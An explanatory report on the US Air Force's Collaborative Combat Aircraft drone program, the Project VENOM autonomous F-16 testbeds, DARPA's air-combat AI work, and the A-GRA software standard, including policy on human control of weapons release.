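# Project VENOM and the autonomy software of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

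## The drone wingman program and the software that flies it

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the United States Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters. A pilot in a crewed aircraft gives the drone a task, and its onboard software determines how to carry it out. The Air Force buys that software separately from the aircraft, often from a different company, and expects to keep changing it for as long as the aircraft fly. It therefore needs ways to test whether the software can do a fighter pilot's job before using it in a war.

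Project VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model) consists of six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, modified so that AI agents, software that controls an aircraft, can fly them. A human pilot sits in the cockpit, watches what the agent does and can take over.

### What the drones are for

The argument for CCA is mostly about quantity. Crewed fighters are expensive, and their pilots need rest, food and constant practice. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen pointed out that autonomous aircraft need none of these during an Air & Space Forces Association panel in February 2026, transcribed in *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use the drones. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, made a similar case to reporters in June, according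 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. He said drones that fly with crewed fighters extend those fighters' reach, improve their chances of survival and supply "mass", the military's word for numbers.

The Air Force is buying CCA in batches called increments. Increment 1's mission is air superiority, which means beating enemy aircraft so that friendly forces can operate. Later drones may scout, jam radars or strike ground targets. Mehta and Marrow (2026) report in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that nine companies hold early contracts for Increment 2, a separate competition.

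Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, told the AFA panel that he expects several types of drone to do different jobs and to pass from one crewed aircraft to another during a mission. He warned against the common picture of one crewed fighter with three drones in place of its wingmen. The drones need not take off from the same bases as the fighters.

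### The two aircraft

In April 2024 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to design, build and test prototypes, passing over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. General Atomics is an established maker of military drones, and Anduril is a much younger defense technology company. The General Atomics prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026). The F stands for fighter, the Q for an uncrewed aircraft and the Y for a prototype. The production versions drop the Y and are now called the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.

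The two aircraft designs have little in common. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, traces General Atomics' Vengeance to a family of drones that share a common core, and Anduril's Fury to a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training. Vengeance can carry missiles inside its body, which helps keep it hard to detect on radar, while Fury has no internal bay and carries its weapons under the wings.

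Both types have now fired a missile. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reported that Anduril's aircraft fired an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, in July 2026. General Atomics' aircraft followed in November. The Air Force calls both events live-fire tests, but the targets were digital, so the shots tested carrying, commanding and releasing a missile more than they tested combat. Both types are due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. The Air Force has promised only "limited details" about the exercise, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

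The Air Force had already awarded both companies contracts on 17 June 2026 to complete development and start production, which Helfrich said was four months ahead of schedule. He insisted that these were not extensions of the prototype contracts. The Air Force had invited all five original bidders to compete again, and the same two won. A YFQ-42A had crashed in April, but Helfrich said the crash played no part in the choice. The contracts cover the first three production lots. Helfrich would not tell reporters how the Air Force will divide those lots between the companies, but said the split depends partly on how fast and at what scale each can deliver.

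### How many, and at what price

The planned numbers have grown since the June contracts. The plan then was for at least 150 aircraft from the two companies by the end of the decade, and eventually around 1,000 CCA of various types, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. On 14 September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told an AFA conference that the service intends to field at least 500 by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, calls this a step up from recently stated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) and Rogoway both take the 500 to be Increment 1 aircraft, though Meink referred more loosely to autonomous fighters like the CCA.

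The two targets are compatible because they have different dates. If the Air Force has only 150 aircraft at the end of 2030, it must add 350 more in about two years to meet the later target.

The price is classified, but Helfrich says the program is meeting or beating its target of one third of the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow put a recent F-35A at about $82.5 million, which makes the target roughly $27.5 million. They report that the Air Force requested about $1.4 billion for development in fiscal 2027, the first year with production money. DefenseScoop reports a procurement request of $996.5 million, plus $150 million for advance procurement. At $27.5 million each, $996.5 million would buy about 36 aircraft if all of it went to airframes. A fleet of 500 would cost nearly $14 billion, so it depends on budgets that Congress has yet to consider.

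Helfrich has disclosed little about performance. He pointed reporters to earlier statements of a combat radius of 700 nautical miles (about 1,300 kilometers), the farthest an aircraft can fly to carry out a mission and still return.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Helfrich explained to the AFA panel that the software on a CCA has two layers.

*Flight autonomy* is the software layer specific to the airframe. It flies the aircraft safely, keeping it in the air and within its limits, and carries out basic functions. A Vengeance and a Fury handle differently, so each needs its own flight autonomy software.

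*Mission autonomy* is the layer that decides how to carry out an assigned task. Helfrich described it as what a pilot generally contributes in combat, including the tactics and procedures that fighter pilots spend years learning. Jensen called it "essentially the pilot in the seat", and his unit treats it rather like a student, adding harder work only once it can reliably stay in its own airspace and avoid other aircraft. The goal is to match a highly proficient fighter pilot, and Jensen did not claim that any supplier had reached it.

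The Air Force separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy because it wants to change them at different speeds. A fault in flight autonomy can crash the aircraft, so there is good reason not to change that software once it works. Mission autonomy needs more frequent updates because tactics go out of date, especially once an enemy adapts. The Air Force can revise it quickly or replace it with another company's software because the safety-critical code is separate and a government-owned standard called A-GRA defines the connection between the layers.

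### One order, from tablet to control surface

An F-22 pilot, whom the Air Force often calls the quarterback, can send a CCA to patrol an area ahead of the formation by entering the order on a tablet in the cockpit. The order can be short. Helfrich compared such orders to football "plays", which a team has rehearsed and can call by name.

A data link carries the order to the drone's mission autonomy software, which has to turn "patrol there" into details such as which route to take, how far to stay from other aircraft and what to do if the sensors detect something. The software outputs a stream of decisions about where the aircraft should go next.

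Flight autonomy takes over at that point. If mission autonomy commands a hard left turn, flight autonomy calculates how to make that turn in that particular aircraft without losing control, then moves the control surfaces and throttle accordingly. Mission autonomy does not have to calculate how far each control surface should move.

The link also carries information back to the pilots. Jensen said that pilots want to see whether the drone is doing what they told it to do, and he thinks trust depends on this. In a strike force of 150 aircraft, most crews will have no tablet and no control over the drones, but they will still have to trust each one to stay in its assigned block of airspace.

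Pilots seem to need to specify less with practice. Helfrich said that when the developers first brought pilots in, the pilots wanted all the information available and control over every small action. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less and gave broader orders. This encouraging account comes from the man in charge of the program, and Jensen, on the same panel, said that the mental load of managing the drones is still "quite high". The F-22 demonstration they described used a stand-in drone, although Rogoway's outlet, TWZ, has since reported that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit.

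### Who decides to fire

The Air Force calls CCA *semi-autonomous*, which in ordinary use means that the aircraft flies itself while people give it tasks. Pentagon policy uses the word more narrowly, for a weapon system that can attack only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. A person piloted it and chose the target, but the drone could finish the chase by itself if the radio link failed.

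Two other terms describe the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the machine waits for someone to approve the attack. With a *human on the loop*, it goes ahead by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Anduril has described its Altius drones both ways, although the hardware is the same and only the rule about who must act differs. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", able to intervene while the drone runs the whole mission. But its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final call to attack or abort, which puts the human in the loop.

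The governing policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The people who authorize or operate these systems must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive does not require constant human control, and it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

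This wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline for the update fell in early September. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes that the revised definition of an autonomous weapon cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. CCA's tactical software is bought separately from the aircraft, so that definition would settle what the Pentagon has to review.

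The Air Force has made a firmer promise about CCA than the directive requires. In its July 2026 announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the service said that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. But in the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapon programs, said the tests showed that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

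The two statements are consistent if a person chooses the target and approves the shot, and the software then carries out the steps of firing. It is harder to tell how much latitude the parameters allow. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so a pilot could approve an attack on a whole formation and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous. Just Security asks what should happen if a formation of tanks scatters before the drones arrive, and enemy fighters can scatter much faster. The Air Force's announcement does not settle what the drone should do if its targets scatter or if jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

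### From simulation to the operational unit

Autonomy software goes through several kinds of trial before it enters service. Simulation comes first, because mistakes there do no damage. Crewed testbeds, such as VENOM's aircraft and an older modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA, then fly the software with a pilot aboard. Stand-in drones let engineers test the tablet and the data link without risking a CCA. The software is next tested on the CCA prototypes and then by the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis, whose members work out how to use the aircraft and tell the suppliers what to fix.

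Each stage is useful only to the extent that its results carry over to the next. Helfrich told the AFA panel that the mission autonomy had behaved in the air as it did in simulation, though his teams were still learning to account for wind and shear.

The stages overlap. Jensen's unit works beside the companies' test teams instead of waiting for a finished product, and software can reach the prototypes before every testbed is ready. Mission autonomy from two suppliers, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, had flown on the CCA prototypes by the February panel. Epperson named VISTA and then "future maybe Venom" as crewed aircraft that help pilots learn to trust such software.

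## How VENOM tests AI agents on crewed F-16s

VENOM grew out of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program to teach AI agents to dogfight. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran ACE. Its agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a one-off test jet built from an F-16 to imitate the handling of other aircraft.

In December 2022, agents from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory flew the X-62A for 17 hours, according to The War Zone's *Six F-16s Getting Autonomous Computer Brains For Combat Drone Trials*. When DARPA (2026) announced the first agent-controlled VENOM flight, it noted that the ACE flights had proved an agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. By May 2024, the Air Force trusted the software enough to put its secretary, Frank Kendall, in the cockpit. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp,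 2024) describes the AI-flown jet chasing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

### What six ordinary jets add

Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, said in 2023 that the X-62A was good for developing control software safely but carried few sensors, The War Zone reported. The VENOM F-16s would have a modern electronically steered radar and equipment that warns of electronic threats.

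Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who managed the work at DARPA until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and dealt with simulations instead of live sensors. An agent with perfect information knows exactly where its opponent is, while a pilot using radar has only an estimate and may lose even that if the opponent jams the radar. The software on the VENOM jets also gets only estimates, and it may handle them badly if it has only ever had perfect information.

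The number of jets also matters because a single X-62A cannot fly as a pair. Small Wars Journal adds that six aircraft flying repeatedly should run into far more unusual situations than one. That is plausible, but it depends on how many of the six are flying, which DARPA's announcement did not specify.

Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, said in January 2023 that ordinary certification might allow one software release a year, while VENOM would allow tens of thousands a week. VENOM's six jets could not fly that many, so she was presumably counting versions that run only in simulation.

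### How an agent gets hold of the controls

An agent needs information from the jet's sensors and a way to steer. The VENOM Autonomy Kit provides both by connecting to the flight controls and to the mission systems, the equipment a pilot uses to find and fight other aircraft.

An agent can steer an F-16 more easily than an older jet because the pilot's stick has no mechanical link to the wings and tail. It sends signals to a flight control computer, which works out how far to move each control surface. The same computer moves the surfaces when an agent is flying, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). Controlling thrust required a physical change, so engineers added an auto-throttle that the agent can operate.

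Valpiani said the team had automated the controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". DARPA calls the interface "novel" but does not explain how the agent's commands enter the flight control computer. Leaving the core software unchanged likely means that engineers don't have to prove again that it is safe, and that the jet keeps its built-in protections, such as the limit on how hard it can turn. It also means the kit could in principle be installed in other F-16s.

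The pilot supervises the agent from the cockpit, a human-on-the-loop arrangement, and flips a switch to give it control or take it back. On the first agent-controlled flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the software in the air and later took it back to land, Aerospace America reported. Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the two test squadrons, said in 2024 that the pilot would also be able to start and stop specific algorithms. He ruled out any flight without a person aboard, according to Brewer and King's *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*.

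### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

The Air Force wants to fly agents that are still learning. Some of them will make bad decisions, so the jet must stay safe even when they do.

King's April 2025 article, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, described the plan for testing AI agents on crewed F-16s. Engineers would first check that the agent's software connected to the aircraft's systems and communicated with them. They would then use an F-16 flight simulator to check that no command could take the jet outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Maj. Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron said the commands must not be able to damage the aircraft or injure the pilot. The engineers would also study how to keep violent maneuvers within what the pilot's body can withstand.

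In the simulator, engineers can deliberately issue a command that a faulty agent might give, such as the tightest possible turn at high speed, and check whether the system reduces it to a safe turn. If the limits hold for any command, engineers do not have to predict every command that a new agent might give. They can then change agents often without having to show each time that the new one cannot damage the airframe.

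An agent can stay inside the envelope and still fly into the ground or another aircraft. The test pilot has to spot that kind of mistake and take over in time.

Engineers were also using simulation to improve the agents. Since 2024 they had been running fights faster than real time, first one against one and then two against two, at short and long range. McMullen said they could run the same scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions varied and recommend changes to its developers.

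Crews then spent months on ground tests, checking the engines, the kit, the test instruments and the jet's general airworthiness, according to King (2026) in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Two squadrons at the same base work on VENOM. McMullen's squadron, which has done most of the early testing, judges whether equipment functions properly. Gagnon's 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron judges whether it is useful in operations.

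### From delivery to first flight

The Air Force made VENOM public in March 2023, when it asked Congress for money to put autonomy software on six F-16s. The first three jets landed at Eglin on 1 April 2024 and the sixth on 1 April 2025. Shephard reported in 2024 that the first flight would come in 2025. The plan always had a pilot aboard, although Shephard ran its report under the headline *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025*.

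By April 2025 the Air Force said that a fully modified jet might be ready to begin testing within 18 months of the first arrivals, or by October 2025. Aerospace Testing International took that as the date for flight tests. The modified jets began flying about eight months later, in June 2026, and pilots used those flights to check that the aircraft still worked properly with the modifications. An agent first took control in July. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force mentioned the delay when they announced the flights on 16 July.

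The Air Force requested nearly $50 million for VENOM in fiscal 2024, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force plans self-flying F-16s to test drone wingmen tech* (2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three F-16s Arrive at Eglin* reported that the request fell to just under $17 million for fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2024 budget also included a request for $392 million associated with CCA, according to Aviation Today's *USAF Plans Sensor Testing for Autonomous F-16s* (2023).

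DARPA has its own budget for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the program that will use the jets. Trimble's *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range* described AIR at its launch as a $70 million program. Aerospace America found in budget documents that DARPA had put more than $132 million into it by July 2026. The two figures may not cover the same work, so they do not prove that the cost nearly doubled. The Air Force's budget requests cannot simply be added to DARPA's total, because requests are not spending and the accounts may overlap.

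### The companies involved

DARPA says only that "multiple performers", its usual term for contractors and research teams, built the kit under ACE. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, is a reasonable guess for one of them. Shephard's *DARPA selects Lockheed Martin for ACE programme* reports that the company won an $11.7 million ACE contract to develop full-size aircraft for testing the program's algorithms, with the work due to finish in December 2023. But the X-62A was also a full-size ACE aircraft, and the contract may have paid for work on that instead.

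DARPA also declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors had developed the agents. Several companies have AIR contracts. The first publicly known recipients were EpiSci, which specializes in autonomous flight, and its partner PhysicsAI (Trimble, *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program*). Lockheed Martin (2024) announced a $4.6 million contract, and BAE Systems received $4 million (The Aviationist, *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million for Autonomous Beyond Visual Range Air*, 2024).

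EpiSci has the clearest public link to the VENOM jets. In *EpiSci's AI Software Spreads To Northrop, USAF Platforms*, Trimble wrote that the company was collaborating with the Air Force's newly delivered fleet of AI-piloted F-16s. That makes EpiSci a likely supplier of agents for VENOM, but it does not establish whose agent flew in July 2026.

### Fighting beyond visual range

AIR continues ACE's work. In November 2022, DARPA asked companies to propose agents for battles between groups of aircraft too far apart for their pilots to see one another. DARPA planned to demonstrate the technology on F-16s with a human on the loop and then transfer it to drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022).

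In a close dogfight, much depends on turning well, but at long range a pilot has to decide when to fire at an enemy seen only as a mark on a display, and when to turn away from a missile the enemy may have fired in return. The mark may be wrong because the enemy is jamming or using decoys. With several aircraft on each side, the pilots must also divide up the targets and keep out of one another's way.

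DARPA is funding two kinds of work to deal with this, according to *AIR*, the program's web page. Some teams build computer models that are fast, account for uncertainty and improve as more data comes in. Others develop the agents, which have to coordinate among several aircraft in real time. The two depend on each other because the agents do most of their practice in simulation. A slow simulated radar limits how much they can practice, and one that is more accurate than a real radar teaches them to trust the real one too much.

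In the air, the agents will follow roughly the same course as human pilots. Valpiani told Aerospace America that they will start with basic dogfighting, then fight one against one at growing distances until the opponents are out of sight. They will then move on to two against two and finally four against four, which he said takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare, with simulated weapons and missiles.

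VENOM has six jets, too few to fill both sides of a four-against-four fight. If agents fly four of them on one side, other crewed fighters or simulated ones will presumably have to play the enemy.

No results from these trials seem to have come out since July. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who took over AIR from Valpiani that month, described a "planned evolution" from single aircraft to several. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. That description covers AI air combat in general and does not establish how far the agents on the VENOM jets have progressed.

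### Has VENOM helped the drone program?

The Air Force has said from the start that VENOM "informs" CCA. In April 2024, Gagnon said more specifically that the aim was to go as fast as safety allowed "to ensure we get CCA flying as quickly as possible", Brewer and King reported.

This prediction was wrong about the first CCA. The Air Force awarded the prototype contracts in the same month that the first VENOM jets reached Eglin. By the time an agent flew one of those jets, in July 2026, both prototypes had flown with suppliers' mission autonomy and the Air Force had awarded the production contracts.

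VENOM's flights cannot have influenced any of those events. Its simulations might have, since they began in 2024 and the Air Force Research Laboratory, a VENOM partner, also did much of the early work behind CCA. But the Air Force does not appear to have attributed any CCA decision to them. When Helfrich described CCA's origins to the AFA panel, he said there would be no CCA without the laboratory and singled out Skyborg, its earlier project to develop software that could fly many kinds of drone.

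The plan for the software had also changed. In 2023, Dertien spoke of putting the work from Skyborg and the X-62A into the F-16s to produce "one core autonomy engine" for different aircraft, The War Zone reported. VENOM would have been an obvious place to develop that engine. The CCA program instead has competing companies supplying mission autonomy software, and they could test it on the CCA prototypes without waiting for an F-16.

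The best argument for VENOM now is its value for later software. Jensen's unit treats the software on the CCA prototypes as a student, while AIR's agents are supposed to eventually fight four against four. Valpiani said DARPA plans to pass its most advanced agents to the CCA program after AIR ends. Much of the planned fleet may not arrive until after 2030, so agents ready in 2028 or 2029 could still be used on it. Aircraft already in service could use them too, because the Air Force intends to keep replacing mission autonomy software.

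VENOM may also help pilots to trust the software. Dale White, then a brigadier general in charge of buying fighters, said in 2023 that this trust "starts now", with autonomy on the F-16. A pilot who feels each turn an agent makes, ready to take over, probably learns things about the agent that a display would not convey. But only a few test pilots will do this, on six jets. The fighter pilots who command CCA will give orders on a tablet from a different aircraft, so their trust will have to come partly from experience of doing that.

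Epperson was making this argument about trust when he spoke of "future maybe Venom" in February 2026. "Future" was accurate, as the first agent flight was still five months away, but a "maybe" in a spoken answer carries little weight.

### What carries over to an uncrewed jet

Even a very good result on an F-16 would leave some questions open about a drone, partly because the F-16's pilot can take over from the agent. If an agent flies 50 practice fights and the pilot takes over in five, the other 45 are useful evidence. But the five matter most for an aircraft with nobody in it, and testers can't see how those fights would have ended without the takeover. They can replay them in a simulator, but then they are relying on the simulator again. A success rate would therefore mean little unless DARPA also published how often pilots took over and why.

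The pilot on a VENOM jet can also stop the agent without using a radio. Someone supervising a CCA needs a working data link, which an enemy will try to jam. VENOM's crews could imitate a lost link by agreeing not to intervene unless the flight became dangerous.

The agent also has to keep its maneuvers within what the pilot's body can tolerate. A pilot watching the agent fly may not know that a hard turn is coming, and so may not tense up beforehand as they could if they were flying. Because of this limit, VENOM cannot show how the agent would fly an aircraft with no one aboard. This probably matters more in a dogfight than at long range, where using the radar well and timing a shot can count for more than turning hard.

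The difference between the F-16 and the drones may be the biggest problem. Valpiani's main argument for VENOM is that its agents work with the same sensors, communications and flight behavior as the rest of the operational fleet, but that fleet is made up of F-16s. For example, an agent might learn how close it can let a missile come before turning away. That distance depends on how quickly the aircraft can turn and accelerate, so a distance that is safe for an F-16 could be too short for a slower drone. Developers would have to retrain or at least adjust the agent for the new aircraft, then test it again.

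An agent's failures in the F-16 should carry over to drones better than its successes. If jamming on a real radar confuses an agent in an F-16, there is little reason to expect the same agent to do better with a drone's radar. DARPA's teams can also use the flights to find errors in the simulations, by comparing what an agent did in the air with what it did in the same simulated fight. They can then correct the models that other agents train on, which would be useful for CCA even if no VENOM agent flew a CCA drone.

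Developers will have to rebuild an agent's connections before it can fly a CCA, unless VENOM's kit uses the A-GRA standard, as CCA do. In that case, the connections could stay largely intact. No public account of VENOM establishes whether the kit uses A-GRA, or whether the jets have flown software from the CCA suppliers Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

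## The government standard that separates software from aircraft

An agent trained on an F-16 can move to a drone, and one company's software can replace another's, only if there is an agreed way for software and aircraft to connect. For CCA, the Air Force has defined that connection in the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a technical standard that the government owns. It is similar to the specification for a wall socket, which lets one company make plugs and another wire houses without coordinating with each other.

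The U.S. Air Force's May 2025 briefing *Air Dominance Architectures* divides the work between the aircraft's maker and a mission autonomy supplier. The maker supplies the flight autonomy and builds an aircraft that complies with A-GRA. The supplier writes the mission autonomy software to the same standard, and the maker then installs it in the aircraft.

A consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA to standardize reference code as well as interfaces, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The consortium also made a software development kit, a set of tools for writing mission autonomy. The code and tools save suppliers some groundwork, but suppliers still have to work out how the aircraft should fight.

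### From Skyborg to a published standard

A-GRA's central idea, software that isn't tied to one airframe, goes back to the Air Force Research Laboratory's Skyborg project. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* dates the Skyborg experiments to at least 2018. The project's autonomy core system first flew in April 2021, on a Kratos UTAP-22 drone at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. It performed basic behaviors for 2 hours and 10 minutes to help engineers judge whether it operated safely, according to Defense Advancement's *Successful First Flight of Skyborg ACS* (2021). The laboratory ran Skyborg with the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys and supports the service's aircraft, so that the research would lead to a product the Air Force could buy.

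A-GRA keeps Skyborg's portability but gives up its single core, so any company that follows the standard can write its own.

The Life Cycle Management Center now looks after A-GRA through its Architecture and Systems Engineering Group. The standard has existed since at least 2024, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*. The center did not announce the standard's public release until 28 July 2026, Smith (2026) reported in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. Private companies are helping to develop it. Merlin Labs, for example, is working on how an aircraft detects a fault, recovers from it and adapts to a changed mission, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

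### What crosses the interface

The Air Force's briefing only outlines what crosses the interface. Mission autonomy sends flight autonomy its decisions about where to fly, and it also needs data from the aircraft's mission systems. General Atomics reported that this data flowed reliably on the YFQ-42A when it flew with Sidekick, the mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace.

Two older Air Force standards serve similar purposes. The *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) defines common messages that vehicles, sensors and software use to exchange orders and information. It lets each program choose its own hardware and way of transmitting the messages. Open Mission Systems (OMS) specifies how a component, such as a sensor or a piece of software, connects to an aircraft's mission equipment. The Air Force has since absorbed OMS into its *Agile Mission Suite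 Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, a sister standard to A-GRA.

It is less clear how much A-GRA takes from UCI or OMS. In August 2025, Col. John Dayton, then a senior official for these architectures, described UCI and OMS as part of a "family of architectures", according to Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*. A U.S. Air Force slide also lists A-GRA beside them. It would make sense for A-GRA to reuse UCI's messages, but the shared listing does not show that it does.

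UCI lets each program adopt only the messages it needs, so two programs can both follow UCI and still have few messages in common. A-GRA has to be stricter if software is to move between aircraft without much rework.

### The argument about vendor lock

Vendor lock is dependence on one supplier because replacing its product would cost too much or take too long. It is a familiar problem with military aircraft. If only the original manufacturer knows how an aircraft's software fits together, the military has to buy every upgrade from that manufacturer, which can charge more because it has no competition.

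The Air Force's case that A-GRA prevents this has four steps:

1. The government owns the interface, so no company can close it to competitors.
2. Every compliant aircraft and every compliant software package uses that interface.
3. Software can therefore move from one aircraft to another cheaply.
4. The Air Force can therefore replace a supplier that falls behind or charges too much.

Government ownership of the standard is the easiest part to accept, especially now that the Air Force has published it. The interface was also in use by February 2026, when both CCA prototypes flew with mission autonomy connected through it. Helfrich said then that this work proved the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. That conclusion also depends on whether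 software can be moved cheaply between aircraft and whether suppliers can be replaced in practice, and the February flights are weaker evidence for both.

### What flew in February 2026

General Atomics announced on 12 February that Sidekick had flown on its YFQ-42A. An operator activated the software from a ground station and sent it commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026).

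On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A used two mission autonomy packages in a single flight. It took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's package, Hivemind, ran a series of test cards, the scripted tasks of a test flight. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own package, Lattice, which completed the same test points before landing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported. The Air Force was not considering Lattice for Increment 1 at the time.

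The switch is good evidence that the two layers are separable, since the aircraft stayed safely in the air while the software directing it changed. But engineers had integrated both packages before takeoff, so the speed of the switch is a poor measure of how much work it takes to add a new one. The switch also involved only one aircraft, and the Air Force needs to run the same package on different aircraft to test whether software can move between them.

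Hivemind comes closest to that. In February 2025 it flew on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, mainly to check its A-GRA connections. That June it scored a simulated air-to-air kill while flying an MQ-20, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026). Testers have also switched an MQ-20 between Hivemind and a government-owned software package that complies with A-GRA.

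Hivemind has since also flown on Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft. It carried out a combat air patrol and target engagement maneuvers before the aircraft switched back to Northrop's Prism software, according to the U.S. Air Force's web page *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. Hivemind has now flown on aircraft from three manufacturers, including the YFQ-44A. Northrop's own CCA contender, Talon Blue, had flown by October, according to Rogoway (2026) in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*. The Air Force may therefore soon have another design on which to repeat the test.

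Press accounts have overstated how many pairings of autonomy software and CCA prototype have flown. *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reported that Sidekick and Hivemind had both flown aircraft from both General Atomics and Anduril. But it also quoted Ben Bradley of Shield AI, who said that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril for flight tests and that Hivemind had flown the General Atomics CCA only in simulation. The Air Force's A-GRA page repeats the broader claim and applies it to the prototypes themselves. The confusion may come partly from Hivemind's flights on the MQ-20, which General Atomics also makes.

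These were the pairings on record by March 2026:

| Mission autonomy | YFQ-42A (General Atomics) | YFQ-44A (Anduril) |
|---|---|---|
| Sidekick (Collins) | Flown | No reported flight |
| Hivemind (Shield AI) | Simulation only | Flown |
| Lattice (Anduril) | No reported flight | Flown |

No software package had flown on both prototypes. Shield AI has to show in simulation that Hivemind can fly both, and Bradley said there wasn't time for flight tests on each.

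The tasks were basic too. Hivemind's test points included handling mid-mission updates and what Shield AI called "initial operational behaviors". Software that can fly to a point and stay in its airspace on two aircraft may still perform well in combat on only one of them.

In a later, harder test on 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCA in formation, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Unless the formation included both designs, the flight tested coordination and tactics more than portability.

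### How long a swap takes

Estimates of how long it takes to change the software run from hours to months, partly because they measure different jobs.

On its A-GRA page, the Air Force promises swaps between platforms "in hours rather than months". Dayton said that replacing a human-machine interface, the displays and controls through which a person directs the software, used to take four months and now takes under five hours. But he was describing laboratory work, and new displays are a much smaller change than new tactics.

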